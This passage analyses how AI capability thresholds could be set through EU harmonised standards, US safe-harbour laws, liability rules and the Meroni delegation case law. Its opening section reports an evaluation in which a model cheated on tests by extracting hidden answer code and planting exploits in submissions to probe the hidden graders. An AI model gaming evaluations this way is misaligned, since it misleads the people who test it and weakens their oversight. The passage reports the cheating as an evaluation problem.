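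### Scoring an AI model that cheats

No law yet sets a numerical limit on what an AI model may be able to do, but the tests such a limit would need already have a similar problem. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

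GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade it.

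METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. (The 40 hours are invented for illustration.)

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No extra safeguards |
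| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Extra safeguards |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Extra safeguards |

The model, its answers and the threshold are the same in every row. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals in software and research tasks. A regulator whose law mentioned only the 40-hour threshold might not be free to consider that other evidence.

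There is a reasonable argument for each way of scoring. Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to know how long a project the model can complete honestly. But the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, so this rule can make a model that cheats a lot look less capable than it is, which is unfortunate in a safety test. Extra filter holes lower a cigarette's tar reading in a similar way, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its model to cheat.

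Counting cheating as success treats finding a hidden answer as days of engineering. The resulting 270-hour estimate, nearly seven working weeks, is also extrapolated far beyond the test tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Yet someone who worries about AI systems breaking out of their restrictions might care more about the exploits than about the engineering. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids deciding whether they count as successes, but it also removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

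### Technical choices and risk judgements

A useful test is whether two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about the choice. A committee of experts can settle questions of fact, such as whether smokers cover the ventilation holes in cigarette filters, how many cigarettes a laboratory must smoke to get a stable average, how long a task takes a skilled person, and whether a detector catches most cheating. It can also settle the counting of hidden faults in a plant's safety system.

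Whether a tar limit should protect the average smoker or the heavy one is a judgement about risk, because it decides who goes without protection. How to score cheating is also a judgement about risk, because it depends on which danger the threshold is meant to prevent. The same is true of choosing which version of a model to test. OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. In a biological-weapon test, a model with its refusals in place would show how much help an ordinary user can get, while a version without them would show what someone could get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model. The version without refusals could score far above a threshold that the other does not reach.

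The treatment of measurement error can decide whether a limit applies. To allow for such error, RIVM treated a brand as over the tar limit only if it gave off more than 12 milligrams, which gave the manufacturer the benefit of the doubt. If a 40-hour law similarly required the whole confidence interval to be above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need extra safeguards even with the estimate of 71 hours. If the law instead applied to any model whose interval reached 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them even with the estimate of 11.3 hours. Statisticians can calculate the interval, but they have no special authority to decide whether the public or the developer should get the benefit of the doubt.

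Some test conditions involve both kinds of choice. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change the 11.3-hour result by rewriting a few sentences. Measuring the effect of the wording is technical work, but choosing whether the wording should discourage cheating requires a judgment about how people will use the model.

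The manufacturers' argument that a limit needs a fixed method applies to AI too. METR had its usual rule before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it couldn't have picked the rule to get a convenient result, and using the same rule each time lets people compare models. But a fixed method for AI is likely to go out of date much faster than a smoking-machine test. A result of 270 hours is already well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Regulators may also be slow to update the method. Nine years after the cigarette directive, the Commission had not used its power to change the test method.

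## What following a standard does in law

The tobacco directive left manufacturers no choice of test method. Most laws that refer to AI standards, however, let a company ignore the standard and show in some other way that it has met its duties. The legislature then has to decide how much to help a company that does follow the standard.

A full shield gives a company the most protection. It ends the case once the company proves that it followed the standard, however careless it was in other ways. Under a rebuttable presumption, a regulator or court assumes that the company met its legal duty until the other side proves otherwise. Where following a standard is only evidence, the judge or jury weighs it with everything else. If a committee put a limit on AI help with biological weapons into a standard, a full shield would make that limit close to law, while a court that treated the standard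 as evidence could still find the limit too lax.

### From request to presumption

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, though this presumption can be rebutted. The presumption applies once a standard requested by the Commission is cited in the Official Journal. Its scope depends on an annex in which JTC 21's drafters match the standard's clauses to parts of the Act. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and invites litigation. They report that independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the annex before the national bodies comment and vote.

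According to the European Commission, following a cited standard shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If it has devised its own way of managing risk, it has to persuade the authorities that its method satisfies Article 9. If it has followed a cited standard on risk management, it only has to show that it followed the clauses, and an authority that still objects has to prove that the system falls short of Article 9. Bisconti and Galisai defend this arrangement because, without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof and every assessor would have to judge proofs that are hard to compare.

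The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and only while the Commission keeps the standard's reference on its published list. It is also limited to the AI Act, so a company that follows a cited standard can still break data protection or consumer law.

Following a cited standard can also determine whether a product needs an outside check. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

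The same amendment shows how much the EU now relies on standards. According to its preamble, late standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. Parliament and the member states therefore postponed the high-risk duties. Duties for uses such as employment and law enforcement now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The committee's delays helped persuade the legislature to postpone the duties, although the committee had no power to do so itself.

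### What EN 18286 covers

The Commission cited EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to reach this stage, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers a provider's quality management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which a company makes sure its AI systems comply with the law. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry from an EU-funded project, describes it as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems, in any sector.

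CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft on which national bodies commented, lists in a table the duties the standard was meant to cover. The published version may differ in places, but the draft shows how narrow a presumption of conformity can be.

| Duty in the AI Act | Coverage in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Testing before, during and after development, Article 17(1)(d) | Covered |
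| Risk management system, Article 17(1)(g) | Covered only if the company's system complies with Article 9 |
| Monitoring after sale, Articles 17(1)(h) and 72 | Covered |
| Reporting of serious incidents, Article 17(1)(i) | Covered |
| Adjusting the system to the company's size, Article 17(2) | Not covered |

The condition on risk management matters most for a threshold. A company could follow every clause of the draft EN 18286 and still get no presumption that its product's risks were acceptable. For that it would have to satisfy Article 9, which a separate standard, prEN 18228, is supposed to help with. EN 18286 therefore works like a rule that a factory must have a safety department. Authorities can check that the department exists and does its job, but the rule doesn't set a limit on accidents.

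An annex to the draft recommends that providers consult people whom an AI system might harm, including about the criteria for accepting a risk to their fundamental rights. But the drafters marked the annex as informative and used "should" in it, so the presumption does not depend on these consultations.

The legal basis for presuming conformity with Article 17 is also uncertain. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) extends the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. When the European Commission revised its request for standards, it referred to Articles 9 to 15, which are in Section 2. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox nevertheless tells clients in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that companies using EN 18286 will benefit from a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The 2026 amendment supports that reading because it mentions a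 presumption for both sections, but it left Article 40(1) unchanged. Companies would probably win this argument after the Commission's own decision, though a court may have to settle it.

Standards bodies sometimes described the standard's legal effect before the Commission had acted. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release of 23 July, promised a presumption of conformity nearly three months before the Commission's citation created one. A week later, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "This standard changes everything". The standard's legal effect is still small in December 2026, because the duties in Article 17 do not begin for another year. BSI's premature claim did little harm, but a similar claim about a catastrophic-risk threshold would be more serious, because a public authority accepts responsibility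 for a private committee's text by citing it.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55 governs the models in the biological-weapon case. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft and attack. The article does not specify how much risk may remain. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law instead of resolving it, which makes the legal category both flexible and uncertain.

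For now the code of practice fills much of that gap. Under Article 56, the Commission's AI Office must encourage such codes, and Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on one to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the current code, and companies choose whether to sign it. A company that neither signs the code nor follows a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

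The code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. Signing still gives a company an agreed way to explain itself, and Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Lawyers read the code much as they would read a statute. In October 2026, the European Commission published a report on Commitment 8 that interprets the wording by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, then turns the result into a checklist for companies.

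The 2024 version of the Act also allowed the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The 2026 amendment removed that power, so a harmonised standard now has a clearer legal advantage over a code than it had in 2024. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, after considering the opinion of a board of member states' representatives.

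Article 40 already covers general-purpose models, so a standard on Article 55 could carry the presumption of conformity without a new law. The Commission would request the standard, CEN and CENELEC would adopt it, and the Commission would cite it, although a member state or Parliament could file a formal objection. The code would then lose some or all of its role, because providers can rely on it only "until a harmonised standard is published". It is unclear whether a standard on model evaluation alone would also end reliance on the code for incident reporting.

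The effect on a threshold would depend on what the committee wrote. If it copied the code's approach, each provider would set and justify its own criteria for accepting risk, and the Commission would have to prove that those criteria were too lax, with no official figure to compare them against. If the committee set a limit itself, such as a cap on how much a model may improve novices' success in a laboratory, most providers would have good reason to treat anything under the limit as safe. If the Commission later wanted to be stricter, it would have to argue against a figure it had cited.

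A fixed limit would also benefit the public, because inspectors could check compliance, companies could not loosen the limit before a release, and competitors would all face the same rule. Article 40 also allows the Commission to cite only parts of a standard. The Commission could therefore accept the committee's test method but not its limit, and keep the decision on acceptable risk with public authorities.

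### Safe harbours in the United States

American states have experimented with stronger legal protection for companies that follow a standard. NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance, and following it helps a company in court mainly where a legislature or judge has decided it should.

Texas comes closest to fully shielding companies that follow a standard from liability. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or others. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

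NIST's profile lists help with biological and other weapons among its twelve risks and suggests actions to take, but sets no limit. A company could also argue that ISO/IEC 23894, which lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, is a recognised framework. The Texas defence therefore rewards a company for having a process and catching its own violations, wherever it has set its risk limits. This is a sensible way to encourage internal reviews. It would be a poor reason to excuse a company from a duty to prevent mass deaths, but the Texas act contains no such duty.

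Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar defence to a company that found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent. The law concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops both the general duty of reasonable care and the defence, so companies that adopted a standard mainly for the defence will not get the legal protection they expected.

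California's SB 53 contains no defence of this kind. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, so a voluntary standard can become enforceable once a company promises to follow it. In one area, incident reporting, developers may follow a federal law or guidance document instead of SB 53's rules if the state's emergency services office finds it at least as strict.

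Two other Californian proposals involving private assessors did not pass in 2025. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage. This went much further than the Texas act, which only limits what a state official can do, because it affected people's right to compensation. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conduct and independence, but would not have protected the companies they audited.

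Under an Ohio law from 2018, a business whose cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, can use that fact to defeat a claim that its poor security led to a data breach. The law covers a smaller harm than an AI catastrophe, but its defence also works against victims. The argument for such laws is that a named framework tells a small business what to do, which fear of lawsuits alone doesn't. But when a business follows the framework and criminals get in anyway, the customer usually bears the loss.

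US federal law on medical devices sets a stricter condition for shielding manufacturers from some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked claims over a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a full safety review. In 1996 the Court had allowed a woman to sue over a pacemaker that the agency had cleared only as substantially equivalent to an older one. The full review took the agency about 1,200 hours on average, and the clearance took about 20. A similar shield for AI would require a public agency to examine the AI model itself, whereas the Commission examines only the standard when it cites one.

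### Compensation for victims

In most American negligence cases, following a standard is only evidence that a company was careful. In the leading case, from 1932, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible because a whole industry can lag behind what care requires. Juries may likewise treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of reasonable conduct, but a victim can argue that the standard was weak.

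American product liability law is similar. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, treats a product as defective if it violates a safety statute or regulation that addresses the risk. Compliance counts in the manufacturer's favour but does not prevent a court from finding a defect. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if it followed mandatory federal safety standards, though a victim can defeat the presumption by showing that those standards were inadequate. Following NIST's framework would not trigger the presumption, because the framework is voluntary. Courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product.

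The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so a model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 rules. Victims must prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

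Under the directive, breach has a much stronger effect than compliance. If a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this. But a company that met every requirement gets no presumption that its product was safe. The court considers the requirements along with the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and other circumstances.

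The directive excuses a defect that results from complying with legal requirements. This exemption is meant to protect companies that had no lawful alternative. It will seldom help a company that followed a harmonised standard, since the standard was voluntary and the company could have built something safer. The company might point to the 2016 *James Elliott* judgment, in which the Court of Justice treated a cited standard as part of EU law, but that status does not make a standard mandatory.

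### A developer that followed every clause

Suppose that in 2029 the Commission has cited a standard on biological risk, and that the other laws have not changed since December 2026. The standard requires a trial that compares novices who use a model with novices who have only the internet. If the model raises their success rate by 10 percentage points or more, the developer must add safeguards. A Californian company finds that 5% of novices succeed without its model and 12% with it, an increase of 7 points. It documents everything and releases the model. A year later someone uses the model to prepare an attack that kills 300 people in France and 200 in Texas. (The standard, the figures and the attack are all invented.)

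| Law | What a regulator can do | What victims can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Investigate, demand safeguards, restrict or recall the model; impose a fine if it proves a breach | Nothing that leads to compensation under the Act itself |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No role | Sue without proving carelessness; the court weighs the standard with other circumstances |
| California's SB 53 | Seek penalties for false statements, a broken framework or an unreported incident | No claim under this law |
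| Texas's AI law | Nothing, unless the company intended a forbidden use | No claim under this law |
| Texas negligence and product law | No role | Sue; the jury treats the standard as evidence |

The Commission would find it easier to restrict the model than to punish the company. Articles 92 and 93 allow it to evaluate a model for systemic risk, demand safeguards and have the model taken off the market without proving that the provider broke the law. To impose a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, it must prove an intentional or negligent breach. The company would point to the presumption and to a result below the limit. To overcome that defence, the Commission would need specific evidence, such as internal warnings that the trial had tested the wrong skills, or reports of attempted misuse that managers ignored. It could also fine the company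 for late incident reporting if the standard did not cover that duty.

The victims' main difficulty would be to prove that the attack would have failed without the model. The company's own trial allows a rough estimate. If the attacker resembled the novices, and if success in the trial tracks success in an attack, then 7 of every 12 successful model users, or 58%, would have failed without it. That is just over the "more likely than not" standard in American civil cases. Texas courts reason similarly in drug cases, looking for studies showing that the drug more than doubled the risk.

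If 20% of novices had succeeded without the model and 27% with it, the increase would still be 7 points, but only 7 of every 27 successful users, or 26%, would have needed the model. The same result under the standard would then favour the company in Texas. French victims would find it easier to prove their case, because under the directive a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victims have shown to be likely.

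The two systems also treat the attacker's share of the blame differently. The directive does not let a company reduce what it owes because a third party contributed to the damage. In Texas, the jury can assign part of the responsibility to the attacker, and a company assigned 50% or less generally pays only its own share. The standard would also not help the company much in arguing that nobody could have foreseen the crime. Developers often make that argument, but it is weak for a company that ran a trial of whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

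Even a complete victory in court might leave most victims without full compensation, because the damages from a large enough attack could exceed the company's assets. The families could also try suing the standards body that chose the 10-point limit. American courts disagree about such claims. In 1996, for example, the New Jersey Supreme Court held the American Association of Blood Banks liable to William Snyder, who had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. Blood banks widely followed the association's standards, and it had not recommended an available indirect test that might have screened out the infected blood. The jury assigned it 30% of the responsibility.

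## Whether EU law allows the power to be delegated

The Commission's citation made the invented 10-point limit a defence for the company, but a private committee had chosen the number. A government that thought the limit too lax, or a developer that thought it too strict, could argue in the EU's courts that the committee should not have been allowed to choose it. That argument would start from a 1950s dispute about scrap metal.

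### Meroni and the scrap levy

The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, was short of scrap iron. To keep the price from rising to that of imported scrap, its executive, the High Authority, made all steel companies share the cost of a scheme that evened out the difference. *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (Patrin, 2021) explains that agencies in Brussels ran the scheme under private law and set each company's rate. Two Italian companies contested their bills.

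The applicants won in June 1958. In *Meroni v High Authority*, one of the two judgments, the European Court of Justice examined Decision No 14/55, by which the High Authority had given the agencies their powers. The Court held that the High Authority could not delegate more power than it had. The High Authority had to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court, but the agencies did not. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers and had to supervise their use. It could not delegate discretion so wide that the agencies would in effect be making economic policy.

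The High Authority had kept the right to refuse approval of the agencies' decisions, but the judges did not think this gave it enough control. Patrin (2021), in a working paper on the Court's file, found that the Advocate General (the Court's independent adviser) and the reporting judge steered the case towards judicial protection. They wanted to know how a company could still get a court to review a decision taken by another body.

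### The ESMA judgment

Lawyers long read *Meroni* as a serious obstacle to giving EU agencies any real discretion. A 2014 case about the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reduced that obstacle. A 2012 regulation allowed ESMA to restrict short selling, which means selling shares one does not own in the hope that the price will fall. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul this power, arguing that it involved a very large discretion "of a political nature".

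The Court refused to annul ESMA's power. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), the judges relied on the many conditions attached to the power. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the financial system, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consider whether its measure would reduce liquidity or create disproportionate uncertainty. It also had to consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify national authorities, and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could specify what counted as a threat.

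ESMA still had to make difficult judgements, such as whether a ban would do more harm than good. But its powers were "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review, according to the paragraph quoted in Repasi's *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2014). *Meroni* therefore no longer rules out all discretion, but the judges gave little guidance on how much is too much. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) cites the Advocate General's concern that agencies might become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". *The European Court of Justice selling us short* calls the decision disappointing, partly for its brevity.

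The looser test may also not extend to standards bodies. The judges pointed out that the agencies in *Meroni* were private entities, whereas the EU legislature had created ESMA. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so on this point they are closer to the *Meroni* agencies.

### The cracked building in Ballymun

In 2004 Irish Asphalt supplied crushed rock to James Elliott Construction, which laid it under the floors of a youth centre it was building in Ballymun, Dublin. After construction finished, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. James Elliott spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt in 2008.

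The Irish High Court found in 2011 that pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, had caused the damage. Tests showed that rock taken from the building did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242:2002, a harmonised standard that CEN had written at the Commission's request. Irish Asphalt appealed. The Supreme Court rejected its arguments under Irish law but asked the European Court of Justice about the standard's legal status and its effect on the contract.

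The EU treaties allow the European Court of Justice to interpret "acts of the institutions, bodies, offices or agencies of the Union", and the standards body CEN is none of these. But in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court held that it could interpret a cited harmonised standard because the standard implements EU law. It relied on earlier cases in which it had interpreted decisions of outside bodies for the same reason.

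The judges started with the legal effects of citation. A product that enjoys the presumption of conformity can carry the CE mark and circulate throughout the EU, and member states may not add requirements of their own. Two years earlier the Court had ruled against Germany for adding requirements for construction products. An authority has to consult the standard to know whether the presumption applies, so the standard "forms part of EU law". The judges accepted that a manufacturer could prove compliance in other ways, but held that this did not remove the standard's legal effects.

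They also relied on the Commission's control over the process, describing the standard as a necessary implementing measure, "initiated, managed and monitored" by the Commission and strictly governed by the directive's requirements. Their evidence was Mandate M 125, the Commission's 1998 request to CEN, whose annexes listed the products and technical characteristics the standards had to cover. CEN had to get its work programme accepted, submit any proposed additions for analysis, report every year with its latest drafts, and send the final drafts to the Commission for confirmation before publication.

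It is unclear whether the controls covered everything the standard relied on. For the sulphur test, EN 13242 referred users to EN 1744-1, which CEN had adopted without a Commission mandate. The judges did not discuss what control the Commission had over EN 1744-1. A harmonised AI standard could likewise take its evaluation method from a document the Commission had not requested.

The Court's other answers favoured the builder. EN 13242 did not bind an Irish court on how or when someone had to prove a breach of contract, so the court could still consider tests on rock from the finished building. The presumption of conformity was meant to let products circulate and did not oblige the court to treat the rock as fit for its purpose under Irish sales law.

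### The Advocate General's reasoning

Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona had also concluded that the Court could interpret the standard, but his reasoning would have changed the system more. According to Volpato's *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* (2017), he wanted the Court to regard harmonised standards as acts of the EU's own institutions or bodies. He argued that the legislature could not reduce the Court's jurisdiction by writing only the essential requirements and leaving the details to others. He also pointed to the Commission's control before and after drafting, and to CEN's legal and financial ties with the EU. He considered the arrangement a "controlled" legislative delegation to a private body.

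If a standard is the Commission's own act, the Commission has to answer for its content, and if it results from a delegation, the delegation has to satisfy *Meroni*. The judges avoided both conclusions by treating the standard as a private body's text that implements EU law. They did not mention *Meroni*, and the Irish court had not asked about it. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, describes the Court as bringing standards into the legal order while leaving the standards bodies at its edge. Volpato thinks that the word "delegation" could open a Pandora's box for the whole system. Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ’s Door to Harmonised European Standards*, had already discussed, in response to the Advocate General's opinion, whether handing rule-making to standards bodies was legal at all.

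### Two readings of the judgment

Dingemann and Kottmann (2020) give the fullest defence of a narrow reading in *Legal Opinion On the European System of Harmonised Standards*, written for the German economy ministry, which wanted to know whether the Commission had drawn the right lessons from the case. They argue that the Court called the standard part of EU law only to establish its own power to interpret it. If standards were ordinary EU legislation, they would need a statement of reasons, publication in full and translation into every official language, and the legislature had provided for none of these.

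They also deny that any delegation took place. The standards organisations work with the Commission by agreement and may refuse its requests, as they did in June 2020 with a request on medical devices. The law itself is supposed to contain safety requirements precise enough for a manufacturer to apply without a standard. On this view, the standard is only a convenient way to meet a duty that already exists. According to Dingemann and Kottmann, a 2017 paper by CEN and CENELEC similarly stressed that harmonised standards are not binding and that the standards organisations are bodies under private law. The European Parliament said that year that "standards cannot be seen as EU law" because legislators determine the level of protection.

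Critics reply that the law often leaves the level of protection open. Volpato cites scholars who think the requirements in many directives are so vague, and the checks on standards bodies so weak, that these bodies exercise wide discretion in breach of *Meroni*.

The narrow reading correctly describes what the Court decided in 2016. In 2018 the Court also repeated, in a case about a diesel fuel standard, that CEN was not an EU body. But the Court has since applied the idea that standards are part of EU law beyond questions of interpretation, in its 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* judgment on access to documents. Dingemann and Kottmann also doubt that the system would respect the limits on delegation if it did involve delegation. Their defence therefore depends heavily on the claim that the law has already made the important choices. That claim is plausible for a directive that states what a machine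 guard must prevent, but much less so for Article 55 of the AI Act, which leaves open how much risk may remain.

The critics have to account for an important difference from *Meroni*, where the steel companies had to pay the levy. A company can ignore a harmonised standard and prove compliance in another way, but this is expensive if authorities and competitors treat the standard as the normal route. Volpato also reads the words "strictly governed" as a hint that the judges considered the existing framework adequate to limit discretion. She adds that the Court's power to interpret standards makes them less immune from judicial scrutiny, although she doubts that anyone could challenge a standard directly.

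Even so, the words "strictly governed" described a mandate that listed types of rock and the properties CEN had to cover. A request for a committee to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable would be much less strict, and the judges would have no reason to assume that what they wrote about the rock mandate applied to it.

### The Commission's checks in practice

The controls that the judges described were not fully applied in practice. The Commission cited EN 13242 in March 2003. According to Dingemann and Kottmann, the Commission for a long time did not systematically check standards before citing them, and its 2002 guidance stated that there was no advance control of the technical work. A 2012 regulation on standardisation changed this by requiring the Commission to assess a standard before citing it. After *James Elliott*, the Commission also began to write more detailed requests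 with expiry dates, cite standards through formal decisions, and use a new group of outside consultants. Most respondents to its 2019 consultation criticised these changes, and many found them too cumbersome.

In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the European Commission accepted that it was responsible for "detailed monitoring" of the AI standards. Seven of its officials are registered observers in JTC 21. Five work in the AI Office unit that supervises the implementation of the AI Act, and the other two are less active. The observers attend plenary, working group and task group meetings and explain the law to the experts, but cannot vote. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months.

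In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and its in-house research centre reviewed all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission also plans to use its own staff instead of consultants for the final assessments. After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can file a formal objection, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

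These checks go well beyond what the Commission did in 2003. Officials can warn a committee early that its draft will fail, and they can refuse to cite the result. But the Commission says they may not interfere in technical content. If a committee proposed the 10-point limit, officials could object that it was inconsistent with Article 55, but they could not change it to 5 points. To set its own figure, the Commission would have to adopt common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so for the high-risk rules, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

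The officials can check whether two laboratories running the trial would get similar results. But to reject 10 points as too lax, they would also need a stated level of acceptable risk to compare it with. If neither the Act nor the request gives one, they can only accept the committee's judgement or substitute their own.

Dingemann and Kottmann argue for an even smaller role for the Commission, which would mainly compare a standard with the request and the law for formal correctness, completeness and consistency. Member states' representatives take part when the Commission issues a request or decides on an objection, but the regulation does not involve them in the check before citation. Dingemann and Kottmann infer that this check was never meant to be a full technical review, which would in any case overburden the Commission's staff. This is a reasonable interpretation of the regulation,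 and it protects the committee's technical independence. But if the Commission checks only the form of a standard, it is harder to argue that it supervises the committee closely enough to satisfy *Meroni*, so letting the committee set the limit becomes riskier.

### A catastrophic-risk limit under the Meroni test

Whether CEN and CENELEC could lawfully set such a limit would depend mostly on how much the Commission had already decided in its request. The three requests below are invented.

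| What the request settles | What the committee decides | Likely view under *Meroni* |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 10 percentage points on novices' added success, and the skills to test | The number of novices, the length of the trial and the statistics | A defined technical task |
| A limit of one added attack in 1,000 years | Which capability to measure, and what result matches that limit | Uncertain |
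| Only that providers should mitigate systemic risk | The harm, the acceptable probability, the capability, the test and the safeguards | Wide discretion |

The first request resembles the mandate on crushed rock. The committee could still make the limit looser or stricter through its test method, but the Commission would have a figure to check the result against.

The second looks like the old toy safety rules, under which a committee converted the legislature's limit on a child's dose of lead into a limit for the material. Scientists could study how much of a toy a child swallows, but an AI committee would have to assume how many people try to make a biological weapon each year. With the 200 attempts in the earlier example, the model would be allowed to raise each person's chance of success from 1 to 1.5 in 100,000. If the committee assumed only 50 attempts, the model could raise it from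 1 to 3 in 100,000, an increase four times as large. Officials could check the arithmetic, but they would have little evidence to correct the assumption.

The third request would be the hardest to defend. The committee would have to decide how much danger to the public is worth accepting for the benefits of more capable models. The judges in *Meroni* refused to leave that kind of policy choice to private agencies. ESMA could act only in narrow circumstances and for a limited time, while a risk limit in a standard would be general and could stay in force for years.

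The EU treaties also reserve the essential elements of a subject for the legislature. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court held that political choices that require weighing conflicting interests are essential elements. If the acceptable probability of a catastrophe is an essential element, the Commission could not set it alone, and under *Meroni* it could not delegate a power it lacked.

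Defenders of the third request could make a serious case that the legislature made the basic choice and left the details to experts. The AI Act defines systemic risk, obliges companies to assess and mitigate it, and expressly provides for harmonised standards on these duties. The defenders could add that companies remain free to ignore the standard, and that in the ESMA case the Court accepted the phrase "threat to the stability of the financial system", which is not precise either. But that phrase came with many other restrictions, and the United Kingdom was challenging a public agency.

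### What a court would probably examine

A legal challenge would most likely target the Commission's decision to cite the standard, because in a 2017 case the EU's General Court treated the publication of such a citation as an act of an EU institution. Dingemann and Kottmann conclude that member states can ask the EU courts to annul the decision. A company or campaign group would find it harder to sue directly, since the treaties restrict who can bring such actions. It could try to raise the issue in a national court, which could then ask the Court of Justice whether the citation was valid.

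The judges would probably begin with the wording of the Act and the Commission's request, as they did with the mandate in *James Elliott*, and ask whether these contained criteria that could have led the committee to a different figure. They would also look at how the officials handled the figure. A record showing that the AI Office had examined the 10-point figure, considered alternatives and explained why it accepted it would help the Commission much more than a completed checklist.

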